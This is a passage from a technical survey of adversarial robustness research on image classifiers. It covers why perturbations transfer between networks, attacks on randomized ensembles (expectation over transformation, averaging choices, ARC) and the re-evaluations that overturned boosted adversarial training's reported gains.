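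The experiment behind this claim is a strange one. Ilyas and colleagues took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a different label by a fixed rule, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave the chosen label. They then stored the image under that label. A person looking at the new training set sees, say, cats that are all labeled as dogs. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10% and normal training 95.3%. Everything visible in the training images pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also be present in real photographs of dogs. When they chose the labels at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%. (Some visible information can leak through in the random version, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh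 found that it accounts for only a small part of the accuracy.)

They linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the relabeled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. Five architectures make a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the models share features.

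Perturbations can also exploit the peculiarities of one network. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn to classify from them. Random switching works well against these perturbations. But the attacker chooses which type to use, and an attacker who knows that the defender keeps a pool of models will look for features that all of them rely on.

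Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, showed that an attacker may not need a model. They subtracted the average MNIST image of one digit from the average image of another and shifted test images of threes and sevens along this difference. In some images, the change was visible as a faint ghost of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. This is direct evidence that the data plays a role in transfer, although two digits centred on a black background are a much simpler case than photographs.

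Some researchers doubt that fragile features in the data fully explain the effect, and Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

### Many directions at once

For a given network, an image has one gradient but many adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient is $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, as long as the image has at least that many pixels. If an attack along the gradient needs only a fifth of the perturbation budget, any direction with a cosine of at least 0.2 will also work within the budget, and up to 25 such directions can be mutually perpendicular.

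They then counted such directions on MNIST with a large Euclidean budget of 5, which allows an average pixel change of about 0.18, three times that of the smallest perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the attacked network, and 25 of these also fooled the other. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other 89% of the time. So adversarial inputs fill a large connected region, much of which the two networks share. For a pair of convolutional networks, the counts were 15 and 2, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

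The networks' boundaries were also close together. Tramèr and colleagues moved from test images in the adversarial direction and reached the boundary of an undefended network after an average distance of 1.64. The boundary of a second undefended network was about 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had gone through an early form of adversarial training. Even with the larger gap, the two distances add up to less than half of the budget, so a full-sized perturbation goes well past both boundaries.

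An attacker can fool one network by perturbing the input in any of dozens of directions. This helps against a pool of networks, because the attacker can choose a direction that also fools the next network.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained models

If ordinary networks share fragile features, a defender might hope that adversarial training, which discourages a network from using them, would also reduce transfer. A recent test found a more awkward pattern. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, computed perturbations on four small architectures and applied them to eight larger ones, with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a budget of 16/255, and an attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. These are the average accuracies of the targets, so lower numbers mean more transfer:

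| Perturbation computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained models did more damage to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, and the most damage to other adversarially trained models. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the image features the models use. In their examples, the adversarially trained network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Models can use many different textures, but every model that recognizes ostriches has to use the bird's shape. A few images are weak evidence for this explanation, but it fits with the finding of Demontis and colleagues that smoother models are better for making perturbations that transfer.

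The size of the effect is hard to generalize to a pool of models. Awad and colleagues trained their models to withstand a budget of 2/255 but attacked them at 16/255. Even at 5/255, a direct PGD attack left none of their adversarially trained models above 13% accuracy, so the targets had little robustness at 16/255. The adversarially trained models also start lower, with between 50% and 72% accuracy on unaltered photographs. A defender who switches among adversarially trained models needs to know how often perturbations transfer within the training budget, which this experiment does not measure.

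### Low transfer with a common perturbation

A low transfer rate between the members of a pool doesn't show that the pool is safe. It means that a perturbation found by attacking member 1 seldom fools member 2. A perturbation that fools both may still exist, but nothing in an attack on member 1 alone steers the search toward it.

The diagrams show changes to an image with just two colour values, each of which the attacker can change by up to 8 steps. The horizontal position is the change to one value, and the vertical position is the change to the other. The square contains every change within the limit, and the unaltered image is at x.

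```
 Error regions overlap        Error regions do not overlap

 +-----------+-----+          +-----+-------+-----+
 |  2 wrong  |both |          |     |       |     |
 +-----------+-----+          |     |       |     |
 |        x  |  1  |          |  2  |   x   |  1  |
 |           |wrong|          |wrong|       |wrong|
 |           |     |          |     |       |     |
 +-----------+-----+          +-----+-------+-----+
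```

In both diagrams, member 1 is wrong when the horizontal value rises by more than 5 steps. An attack that starts at x and follows member 1's gradient moves straight to the right, which fools member 1 but not member 2. An attack on member 2 also leaves member 1 correct, so the transfer rate is 0% in both diagrams. But on the left, the attacker can change both values by 8 steps, land in the top right corner and fool both members, so a randomized ensemble of the two has 0% accuracy on this image. On the right, fooling both members would require raising and lowering the same value at once, which is impossible, so an ensemble with equal sampling probabilities keeps 50% accuracy.

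PGD normally starts from a random point, but the measured transfer rate is still misleading. On the left, an attack on member 1 never changes the vertical value, so it fools member 2 only if that value starts more than 5 steps up, which happens in 3 out of 16 cases. An evaluator would measure a transfer rate of about 19% for this image, even though a perturbation that fools both members always exists.

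Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset on which perturbations don't transfer between two classifiers. They added a marker to the two centre pixels of images of threes and sevens, giving the pixels opposite signs in a three and the same sign in a seven. A linear classifier can't use this marker, but a quadratic one can tell the digits apart perfectly with it, because it can multiply pairs of pixels. Without the marker, perturbations transferred between the two classifiers more than 60% of the time. With it, ordinary perturbations still fooled the linear classifier and changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other classifier. Combining them fooled both. If the limit applies to each pixel, the combination is no larger than the larger of the two perturbations, because they change different pixels. Its Euclidean length is greater than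 that of either one, since perpendicular perturbations of lengths $a$ and $b$ have a combined length of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$.

The gradients give a rough estimate of how much more budget an attacker needs to fool two members with one perturbation. Suppose the attacker moves in the direction halfway between the two members' gradients, whose cosine is $c$. Each member's loss then rises by $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times as much as it would under a direct attack. This factor is 0.71 at a cosine of 0, where transfer is close to nil, and 0.5 at −0.5. It reaches zero only at −1. So if a direct attack on each member needs less than 71% of the budget, one perturbation can fool both even when their gradients are perpendicular, as far as the straight-line estimate holds. Direct attacks on ordinary networks usually need far less than that. Training the members so that their gradients point apart can therefore help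 only if each member is already fairly hard to fool.

Transfer rates also depend heavily on the attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested two attacks on the same pair of MNIST networks. Perturbations from a single step along the gradient transferred 95% of the time, and those from a method that searches only the small region around the image where the network behaves linearly transferred 17% of the time. For 70% of images, none of the second method's perturbations transferred. An evaluator who had used only that method would have thought the networks very different.

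When a perturbation transfers, it fools both models on that image, so the measured transfer rate is a lower bound on the share of images that have a shared perturbation, and the true share may be higher. In MulDef's MNIST pool, perturbations made for one member seldom fooled the others, yet PGD on the members' summed losses removed most of the pool's accuracy.

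## Attacking every model in the pool at once

The attack on summed losses that removed most of MulDef's protection is a simple case of a general method called expectation over transformation. The attacker works out how well a perturbation does on average over the defense's random choices, then changes the perturbation to improve that average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) applied this method to defenses that rely on randomness.

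### Averaging over the draw

For a randomized ensemble, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the expected loss $\sum_i \alpha_i \ell_i(x+\delta)$ the most. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so PGD needs only one change. At each step it moves along

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of member $i$'s loss at the current perturbed image. Suppose two members are equally likely, and at some pixel their gradients are +3 and −1. The average is +1, so the attacker makes the pixel brighter at every step instead of changing direction with the draw.

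Computing this average exactly for a pool of five members takes five times as much computation as attacking one network. With 900 paths, as in hierarchical random switching, the attacker would instead average over a few randomly drawn paths and draw new ones at each step.

A few samples can be enough to defeat a randomized defense. Athalye and colleagues examined one that randomly drops some of a network's internal activations. Its developers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step of an iterative attack, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of about 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255.

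Another defense randomly resized each ImageNet photograph and padded it with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible versions of the input. Each version works like a separate model in a pool, except that all the models share one network and differ only in how they prepare the image. The developers attacked a small fixed set of versions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set. They optimized over the whole distribution instead, and accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the network misclassified it in all ten random draws. A perturbation that fools the network on 80% of draws would meet that criterion only about 11% of the time.

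### Logits, probabilities or losses

A network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. An attacker can average the models' logits, probabilities, or losses, and each choice gives a different attack.

The difference is easiest to see with two labels. Let $m_i$ be member $i$'s margin, the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one. The member is right as long as $m_i$ is positive, and it gives the correct label the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-m_i})$. All three attacks push the margins down, but they divide the push differently. Take three equally likely members. The current perturbation has already fooled member 1 (margin −4), has nearly fooled member 2 (margin 1) and has barely affected member 3 (margin 4).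 The table gives each member's share of the push:

| What the attacker averages | Weight on member $i$ | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | $\alpha_i$ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Probabilities | $\alpha_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$ | 7.6% | 84.8% | 7.6% |
| Losses | $\alpha_i\,(1-p_i)$ | 77.4% | 21.2% | 1.4% |

An attacker who averages the losses directs three quarters of the push at member 1, which already misclassifies the input. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising the average loss by making member 1 more wrong.

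An attacker who averages the models' probabilities concentrates on the model closest to changing its answer. The average probability of the correct label is also a smooth version of expected accuracy, which the attacker wants to lower. But the attack does little to change the output of a model that still gives the correct label a very high probability.

Averaging the logits amounts to attacking a deterministic ensemble, while the defender runs a randomized one. If the attacker pushes member 1's margin down to −6, the average of the three margins becomes negative and the deterministic ensemble gives the wrong answer. Members 2 and 3 are still right, so the randomized ensemble keeps 67% expected accuracy.

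Researchers haven't settled on which quantity to average. Athalye and colleagues write their method as an average of output probabilities. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) averages the gradient of the loss over ten random transformations. Against this attack, the transformations no longer made the network more robust. The usual version of PGD for randomized ensembles also averages the losses, and Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that it can miss perturbations that fool some members.

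A fourth option is a loss that falls to zero for each member as soon as that member is fooled. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) uses such a loss. In the example, it would give member 1 no push, member 2 about 92% of the push and member 3 about 8%.

### The best attack on five known models

Perdomo and Singer downloaded five ImageNet networks with different architectures and picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The budget was a Euclidean length of 0.8. Spread evenly, this changes each colour value by about half a step out of 255, a sixteenth of the standard budget on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average accuracy of the five networks, which is also the expected accuracy of a uniform draw. The last column gives the accuracy of whichever network does best on each image:

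| Attack | Uniform draw | Best network for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Made for one network | 70.2% | 99% |
| On the averaged logits | 26.2% | 55% |
| On the sum of the losses | 16.2% | 36% |
| Random choice among 30 perturbations | 15.1% | 24.2% |

Choosing a network at random seems to work well against an attack on one network, but its accuracy falls to 16.2% against an attack on the sum of the losses. When the attacker uses a single perturbation, the last column gives the share of images that at least one network still classifies correctly. By this measure, Perdomo and Singer's attack fooled all five networks with one tiny perturbation on 64% of the photographs, compared with 45% for the attack on the averaged logits. Some of that gap may come from the search method. They ran their own attack for 40 steps, while for the averaged logits they used a competition-winning method that takes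 five steps by default, though they also tried nearby settings.

The last row comes from treating each image as a game between defender and attacker. The attacker starts with equal weights on the members and finds the perturbation that does the most damage under those weights. The attacker then lowers the weights of the members that this perturbation fooled, so the next one concentrates on the others. After 30 rounds, the attacker picks one of the 30 perturbations at random. This mixture barely changes the result for a uniform draw, where a single good perturbation is enough, but it matters if the defender can adjust the sampling probabilities. No choice of probabilities could have kept more than 24.2% accuracy against it, even if the defender had chosen them separately for each image.

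Pools with very different members can fail in the same way. Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, blanking out a different random 75% of the pixels for each. An attack on one classifier fooled only that one, so average accuracy was 80%. To find the best single perturbation against the whole pool, they checked which combinations of the five classifiers' answers the attacker could reach within the budget. This attack cut average accuracy to 12% and fooled all five classifiers on 70% of the images.

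Perdomo and Singer proved that finding the best perturbation against a pool of linear classifiers is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also proved that if some perturbation within the budget fools every member, gradient steps on a weighted sum of suitable losses approach it efficiently. For linear classifiers, then, the search is hard only when no such perturbation exists, and in that case the defender is already fairly well protected.

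### Combining different kinds of defense

These tests used ordinary networks, and a defender might expect components that work on different principles to be harder to attack together. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on systems that run every component on every input. A perturbation that gets past all the components would also defeat a defender who picks one at random.

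One system combined a general classifier with 20 specialists, each of which covered only some of the ten digits. Its developers expected that no attacker could fool all the relevant networks at once. He et al. added up the losses of the general classifier and every specialist that could output the chosen wrong label. For every test image, they found a perturbation that made all these networks output that label. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 2.50, compared with 1.38 for attacks on a single ordinary network.

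He and colleagues also combined three published detectors of adversarial images into a system that rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Perturbations made for one detector got past the others between 18% and 96% of the time. On CIFAR-10, attacking all three together took perturbations with an average length of 0.18, about 60% more than the 0.11 needed for an undefended network, but they still judged the change imperceptible. The low transfer rates between some of the detectors hardly helped the defender, since a joint attack doesn't depend on transfer.

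### A secret draw from a secret pool

All these attackers had the weights of every part. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed hiding them. It places an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, in front of the classifier. The autoencoder tends to restore a perturbed image to a roughly normal one, and separate detectors reject images that look too unusual. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random when the system runs.

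Meng compares the variety of autoencoders to the many possible keys of a cipher. The attacker knows the classifier but not the autoencoders, a setting called gray-box. In Meng's tests, accuracy on perturbed images was 0% when the attacker knew the autoencoder and 80% when the attacker had to guess which one was in use.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, defeated MagNet without learning any of its secrets. They trained 32 autoencoders, twice as many as the defender's 16, and searched for small perturbations that worked against all of them. They also made their own detectors stricter than the defender's to leave room for error. The perturbations succeeded against the real system on 99% of MNIST images and all the CIFAR-10 images.

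Those rates don't mean much by themselves, because the attack could make the perturbation as large as it needed. The perturbation's size is more informative. MagNet raised its average length from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a length of 0.45 is about the same as changing every colour value by two steps out of 255.

The comparison with ciphers fails because a wrong key decrypts nothing, even if it came from the same generator as the right one. But if the attacker trains an autoencoder the same way the defender did, it is a good substitute for the defender's.

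### Substitutes for a production model

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much a hidden model protects a deployed system. Gmail used a small network called Magika to recognize the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published the network's weights, so an attacker had full access to it. With Google's permission, the researchers tested 1,130 files of 113 types and measured the size of an attack by the number of bytes it changed.

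An attacker with the real weights could make Magika misidentify about 90% of the files by changing five bytes in each. The next test assumed that Google had kept the published recipe but deployed a retrained model with secret weights. When the attacker trained one substitute on similar data and made perturbations against it, only 35% of them fooled the hidden model, even with ten changed bytes. When the attacker trained more substitutes and made each perturbation fool all of them, the success rate came close to that of a direct attack. The target was one hidden model, not a randomized ensemble, but each member of a hidden pool would be in the same position.

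Attackers also got around other secrets. A different architecture made the attack harder, so attackers used substitutes with many architectures. When the defender hid which parts of a file the network reads, attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time with up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different parts. They needed fewer if they first sent test files to narrow down the hidden choice. Nasr and colleagues then trained the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's, but attackers overcame most of the effect by repeating this training on their own substitutes.

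A defense based on a secret key did hold up. Before the network reads a file, the system scrambles each 16-byte block with one round of AES, a standard cipher, using a key that only the defender has. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes under a microsecond per file, and Google deployed the defense. Extra rounds lowered accuracy on ordinary files too much.

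### What size and secrecy would have to achieve

A training recipe can produce an endless supply of networks, each from a different random start. The defender's pool is a sample from this supply, and an attacker who knows the recipe can train their own sample. For a given image, let $q$ be the largest share of the supply that any one perturbation within the budget can fool. If the attacker finds this perturbation, it will on average fool the same share of the defender's pool, whatever the pool's size. A network drawn uniformly from the pool therefore has an expected accuracy of at most $1-q$ on that image, or 20% if $q$ is 80%.

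An attacker who has the members' weights can do better than this by exploiting their individual quirks. A larger pool reduces that advantage, because one perturbation then has to work against more networks, but it can't raise the limit of $1-q$. Raising the limit requires a recipe whose networks fail on different inputs.

For secrecy to protect the pool, attacks built on the attacker's own copies must seldom work on the pool's models. This requires a secret with too many possible values to try, and perturbations made under one value must seldom work under another. Random starting weights have enough possible values, but perturbations often transfer between models trained from different ones, as the attacks on MagNet and Magika show. The key in front of Magika seems to meet both conditions.

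The remaining protection is the computation needed to train copies. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack down doesn't make a defense more robust, so an evaluation shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues have a more modest aim, to make the network hard enough to attack that it is no longer the weakest part of the system. By that standard a secret key can be worth having, though they suspect theirs works because file types look so different from one another. They expect that scrambling the input could reduce accuracy more on tasks with subtler patterns, which probably include recognizing objects in photographs.

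## How a standard attack overstated the robustness of randomized ensembles

PGD on the averaged losses or logits defeated several randomized defenses and became the usual test for new ones. But it can miss many of a pool's errors. The clearest case is boosted adversarial training, a pool of two networks that appeared to beat adversarial training by 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Two groups later tested it with other attacks, and both found it less robust than a single adversarially trained network.

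### Boosted adversarial training

In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained one network, perturbed the training images to fool it, and then trained a second network normally on the perturbed images. Like the members of MulDef, the second network resisted perturbations made for its predecessor but not those made for itself. The defender draws the first network most of the time. Pinot and colleagues tried a range of sampling probabilities and reported results for 80% on the first network and 20% on the second. When Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the procedure, the best probability for the first network was about 90%.

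Adding the second network gives the attacker new ways to cause an error, but each works only when the defender draws that network. Pinot and colleagues proved that some pair of this kind beats any single classifier if the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. Their experiments had no such penalty and used only the usual limit on how much an input could be altered.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the pair had 55% robust accuracy and a single adversarially trained network had 42%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the figures were 40% and 26%. The pair lost two or three points on unaltered images. The pair's first member on CIFAR-10 was a different network from the one that scored 42%. It scored 46% on its own, so switching added nine points rather than 13.

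Pinot and colleagues computed the average over the two members exactly, ran PGD for 100 steps from three random starts, and kept the perturbation with the highest loss. Doubling the number of steps did not change the result. Accuracy fell to zero with a large enough perturbation budget, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. These checks can detect an attack that stops too early or is disrupted by noise, but not one that reliably maximizes the wrong quantity.

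A rough calculation suggests that the attack on the whole pool did no better than an attack on one member would have. Suppose the attacker ignores the second network and runs PGD on the first, which leaves the first with 46% accuracy. The second network trained on this kind of perturbation, so suppose it gets 90% of the images right. Expected accuracy is then $0.8 \times 46 + 0.2 \times 90$, or about 55%.

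### How averaging can miss an error

Take two classifiers that each look at one of two input values:

$$f_1(x) = x_1 + 0.9 \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = x_2 + 0.9$$

The defender picks one of two classifiers at random, each half the time. A classifier answers "positive" when its score is above zero. The input is the origin, $(0, 0)$, and its correct label is positive. Both classifiers give it a score of 0.9, so both are right. The attacker can perturb the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

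To fool the first classifier, the attacker has to lower $x_1$ by more than 0.9, which is within the budget. But the averaged attack follows the sum of the two gradients, which lowers both values equally. It stops at the edge of the budget, at about $(-0.71, -0.71)$, where each classifier still has a score of 0.19:

| Perturbation | Score of $f_1$ | Score of $f_2$ | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
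|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 100% |
| $(-0.71, -0.71)$, averaged attack | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |
| $(-1, 0)$, attack on $f_1$ alone | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 50% |

An evaluator who relied on the averaged attack would report 100% accuracy on this input, when the true accuracy under attack is 50%. The attack found the perturbation with the highest average loss, but that perturbation makes both classifiers less confident without making either one wrong. More steps or a different starting point therefore wouldn't help.

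The averaged attack gives the wrong accuracy only when the budget is between 0.9 and about 1.27 ($0.9\sqrt{2}$). Below 0.9, no perturbation fools either classifier, so 100% is correct. Above 1.27, moving along the diagonal takes both scores below zero, and the attack correctly finds 0%. Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero therefore does not show whether the attack works at the budget of interest.

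Pinot and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose search for the smallest successful perturbation has a similar problem here. If it works on the averaged scores, the smallest perturbation that takes the average below zero has length 1.27. When a perturbation exceeded the budget, they used the unaltered image instead, which in this example would again give 100% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.8, the pair had 53% accuracy in this test and the single network had 35%.

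Whether averaging works can depend on how confident the members are as well as on where they go wrong. If both classifiers' scores were ten times larger, their boundaries and errors would stay the same. But the average loss would be 0.14 at $(-0.71, -0.71)$ and 0.66 at $(-1, 0)$, and an averaged attack from a random start would usually find the error.

### Attacking a classifier that isn't in the pool

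Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed this for linear classifiers with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. If member $i$ has weights $w_i$, the gradient of the averaged loss is

$$g = -y\sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ currently gives to the wrong label. This is also the direction of the gradient for a single linear classifier whose weights are the sum in the formula. So each step of the averaged attack is an ordinary PGD step against a blended classifier, which the defender never uses. In the example, the blended classifier's boundary runs diagonally, and the attack heads straight for it.

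They call an attack consistent if it always finds a perturbation that lowers expected accuracy when one exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. To prove that the averaged attack is inconsistent, they use two classifiers with opposite weights, $w$ and $-w$, and the same positive constant $b$. At the origin, the two gradients cancel, so the attack doesn't move, even though half the budget is enough to fool either classifier.

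This proof works only if the attack starts at a point exactly balanced between the two classifiers. From almost any random start, one gradient is slightly stronger, and the attack on averaged losses moves towards an error. An attack on the averaged logits never moves, because the two scores add up to $2b$ everywhere and the gradient of their sum is zero. Pinot and colleagues averaged the logits in their PGD attack, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found that averaging logits instead of losses made little or no difference on the actual networks.

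Perdomo and Singer had already pointed out in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag replaced the average with an attack that deals with the members one at a time and checks their actual answers. They called it ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. For linear classifiers it works like this:

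1. Start with no perturbation and take the members in order of sampling probability, most likely first.
2. Find the direction of the current member's nearest boundary and the distance to it, $\zeta$.
3. Add a push in that direction to the current perturbation, then rescale the result to the full budget.
4. Work out the expected accuracy. If it has not risen, keep the new perturbation. Otherwise go back to the old one.
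5. Move on to the next member.

The push has to be strong enough to fool the current member even after rescaling, whatever the earlier steps did. When the boundary is within the budget $\varepsilon$, its size for every member after the first is

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - \zeta}\left|\frac{y\, w_i \cdot \delta}{\lVert w_i\rVert} + \zeta\right| + \rho$$

where $\delta$ is the current perturbation and $\rho$ is a small margin, 5% of the budget in their code. The push grows as the boundary gets closer to the edge of the budget, because there is then less room for anything else. For the first member there is no earlier perturbation, so the attack simply goes the full distance towards the boundary.

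In the two-classifier example with a budget of 1, ARC first moves to $(-1, 0)$. This fools $f_1$ and cuts expected accuracy from 100% to 50%, so ARC keeps the move. The boundary of $f_2$ is 0.9 away, so the next step has length $10 \times 0.9 + 0.05 = 9.05$. Adding it gives $(-1, -9.05)$, and rescaling to the budget gives about $(-0.11, -0.99)$. Now $f_2$ is wrong and $f_1$ is right again. Expected accuracy is still 50%, so ARC keeps the change and ends with the correct answer of 50%.

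Because networks have curved boundaries and more than two labels, ARC approximates each network by a linear function at the current perturbed image. For every other label, it divides the gap between the two logits by the size of the difference between their gradients, which estimates the distance to that boundary. It then moves the image toward the nearest boundary. The approximation holds only locally, so ARC limits each move to a step size and repeats the whole pass, 20 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. Checking every label is slow when there are many, so ARC can instead check only the four with the closest logits. On CIFAR-100, this cut the running time from 50 minutes to less than four and changed the measured accuracy by no more than about 0.1 points.

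Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC is consistent for linear classifiers, which means it is guaranteed to cause an error if one is possible, but not necessarily the worst error. With a budget of 1.5 in the example, a single pass of the linear version ends at about $(-0.81, -1.26)$, which fools only $f_2$, while the averaged attack moves to $(-1.06, -1.06)$ and fools both classifiers. Neither attack is always stronger, so an evaluator can run both and keep the more damaging perturbation for each image.

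### What remained of the gain

The re-evaluation covered several datasets and architectures. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the pairs, with budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks. The single network in each row is the first member of that row's pair.

| Dataset and network | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Pair, averaged PGD | Pair, ARC |
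|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The CIFAR-10 pair seemed to beat the single network by 15 points under averaged PGD, but under ARC it lost 20 points and fell below the single network. The ImageNet pair went from almost 12 points ahead to nearly five behind. Four other architectures on CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal, and their pairs scored three to six points below the single network.

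Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the pair under ARC with the single network under PGD, which makes the pair look worse than it is. ARC is slightly stronger than PGD even against one network. When ARC is used against both, the CIFAR-10 pair is 1.7 points behind the single network instead of five, and the ImageNet pair is 1.5 points behind, so the supposed gain from switching still disappears.

Strengthening PGD in the usual ways did not reveal the problem. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the pair's measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.80% when the attack began at a random point, and to 62.95% when it began at ten random points and kept the perturbation with the highest averaged loss. Although more restarts should strengthen an attack, here they raised the averaged loss and caused slightly fewer errors, as one would expect from the table for the two linear classifiers.

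Ordinary PGD could have exposed the overestimate without any new method. An attacker can run it on each member separately and use the more damaging perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, PGD leaves the first member right on 45.66% of images and the second right on none. For the images where the first member holds out, the attacker fools the second, which leaves at most the 90% chance of drawing the first. For all the others the attacker fools the first, which leaves at most 10%. Expected accuracy can then be no higher than

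$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 54.34\% \approx 46.5\%$$

This is nearly 15 points below the 61.10% that averaged PGD gave, and less than one point above the accuracy of the first member alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a simpler form of this attack, PGD on the first member only. It lowered accuracy more than the averaged attacks did when the defender drew that member at least 80% of the time.

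They also varied the sampling probabilities and reported that, under ARC, the best policy was to use the first member every time, without switching. The SVHN row seems to contradict this, because ARC gives the pair 52.01% and its first member 49.01%. But the per-image calculation, using ARC's figures for the separate members, puts the pair at no more than 49.2%. So ARC overestimated the pair's accuracy by almost three points, and the pair's gain over its first member is at most 0.2 points.

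### A second attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, broke the same defense in a different way. They built the pair from nine-layer convolutional networks and attacked it on CIFAR-10:

| Attack on the pair | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| None | 79.08% |
| PGD on the averaged logits | 60.72% |
| Perturbations made for the first network | 54.60% |
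| PGD on the averaged probabilities | 37.37% |

A single adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 45.08% accuracy. As in the other re-evaluation, attacking only the first network lowered accuracy more than attacking the averaged logits of both.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the overstated robustness to the attack combining the networks' logits, while the defense uses only one network for each prediction. They kept PGD but averaged the two networks' probabilities instead, and this change alone cut accuracy by 23 points.

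Averaging the networks' losses failed about as badly as averaging their logits, even though it does not blend the logits. The second network's weakness probably explains why, because an attack can keep raising the average loss by making an already fooled network more wrong. Suppose the defender draws the second network 10% of the time and the attack lowers that network's probability for the correct label to one in a million. Its loss is then 13.8, which adds 1.38 to the average. Pushing the first network just past its boundary between two labels gives it a loss of about 0.7, which adds only about 0.63. But fooling the first network lowers expected accuracy by 90 percentage points, while fooling the second lowers it by 10.

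Averaging probabilities fixes this for a robust network paired with a weak one, because the attack shifts to the robust network once the weak one is clearly wrong. It fails in the two-classifier example, where the average probability of the correct label is 0.55 at $(-0.71, -0.71)$ and 0.59 at $(-1, 0)$. An attacker who minimizes that average still picks the first point, which fools neither classifier.

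ARC is also weaker when all members are equally likely, because sorting them by sampling probability then gives a fixed, arbitrary order in which the same member always comes first. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduced ARC-R, which visits the members in random order. In CIFAR-10 tests with equally likely members and a perturbation budget of 8/255, covering several architectures and training methods, ARC-R outperformed the original ARC and averaged versions of PGD, FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

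## Training the models to fail on different inputs

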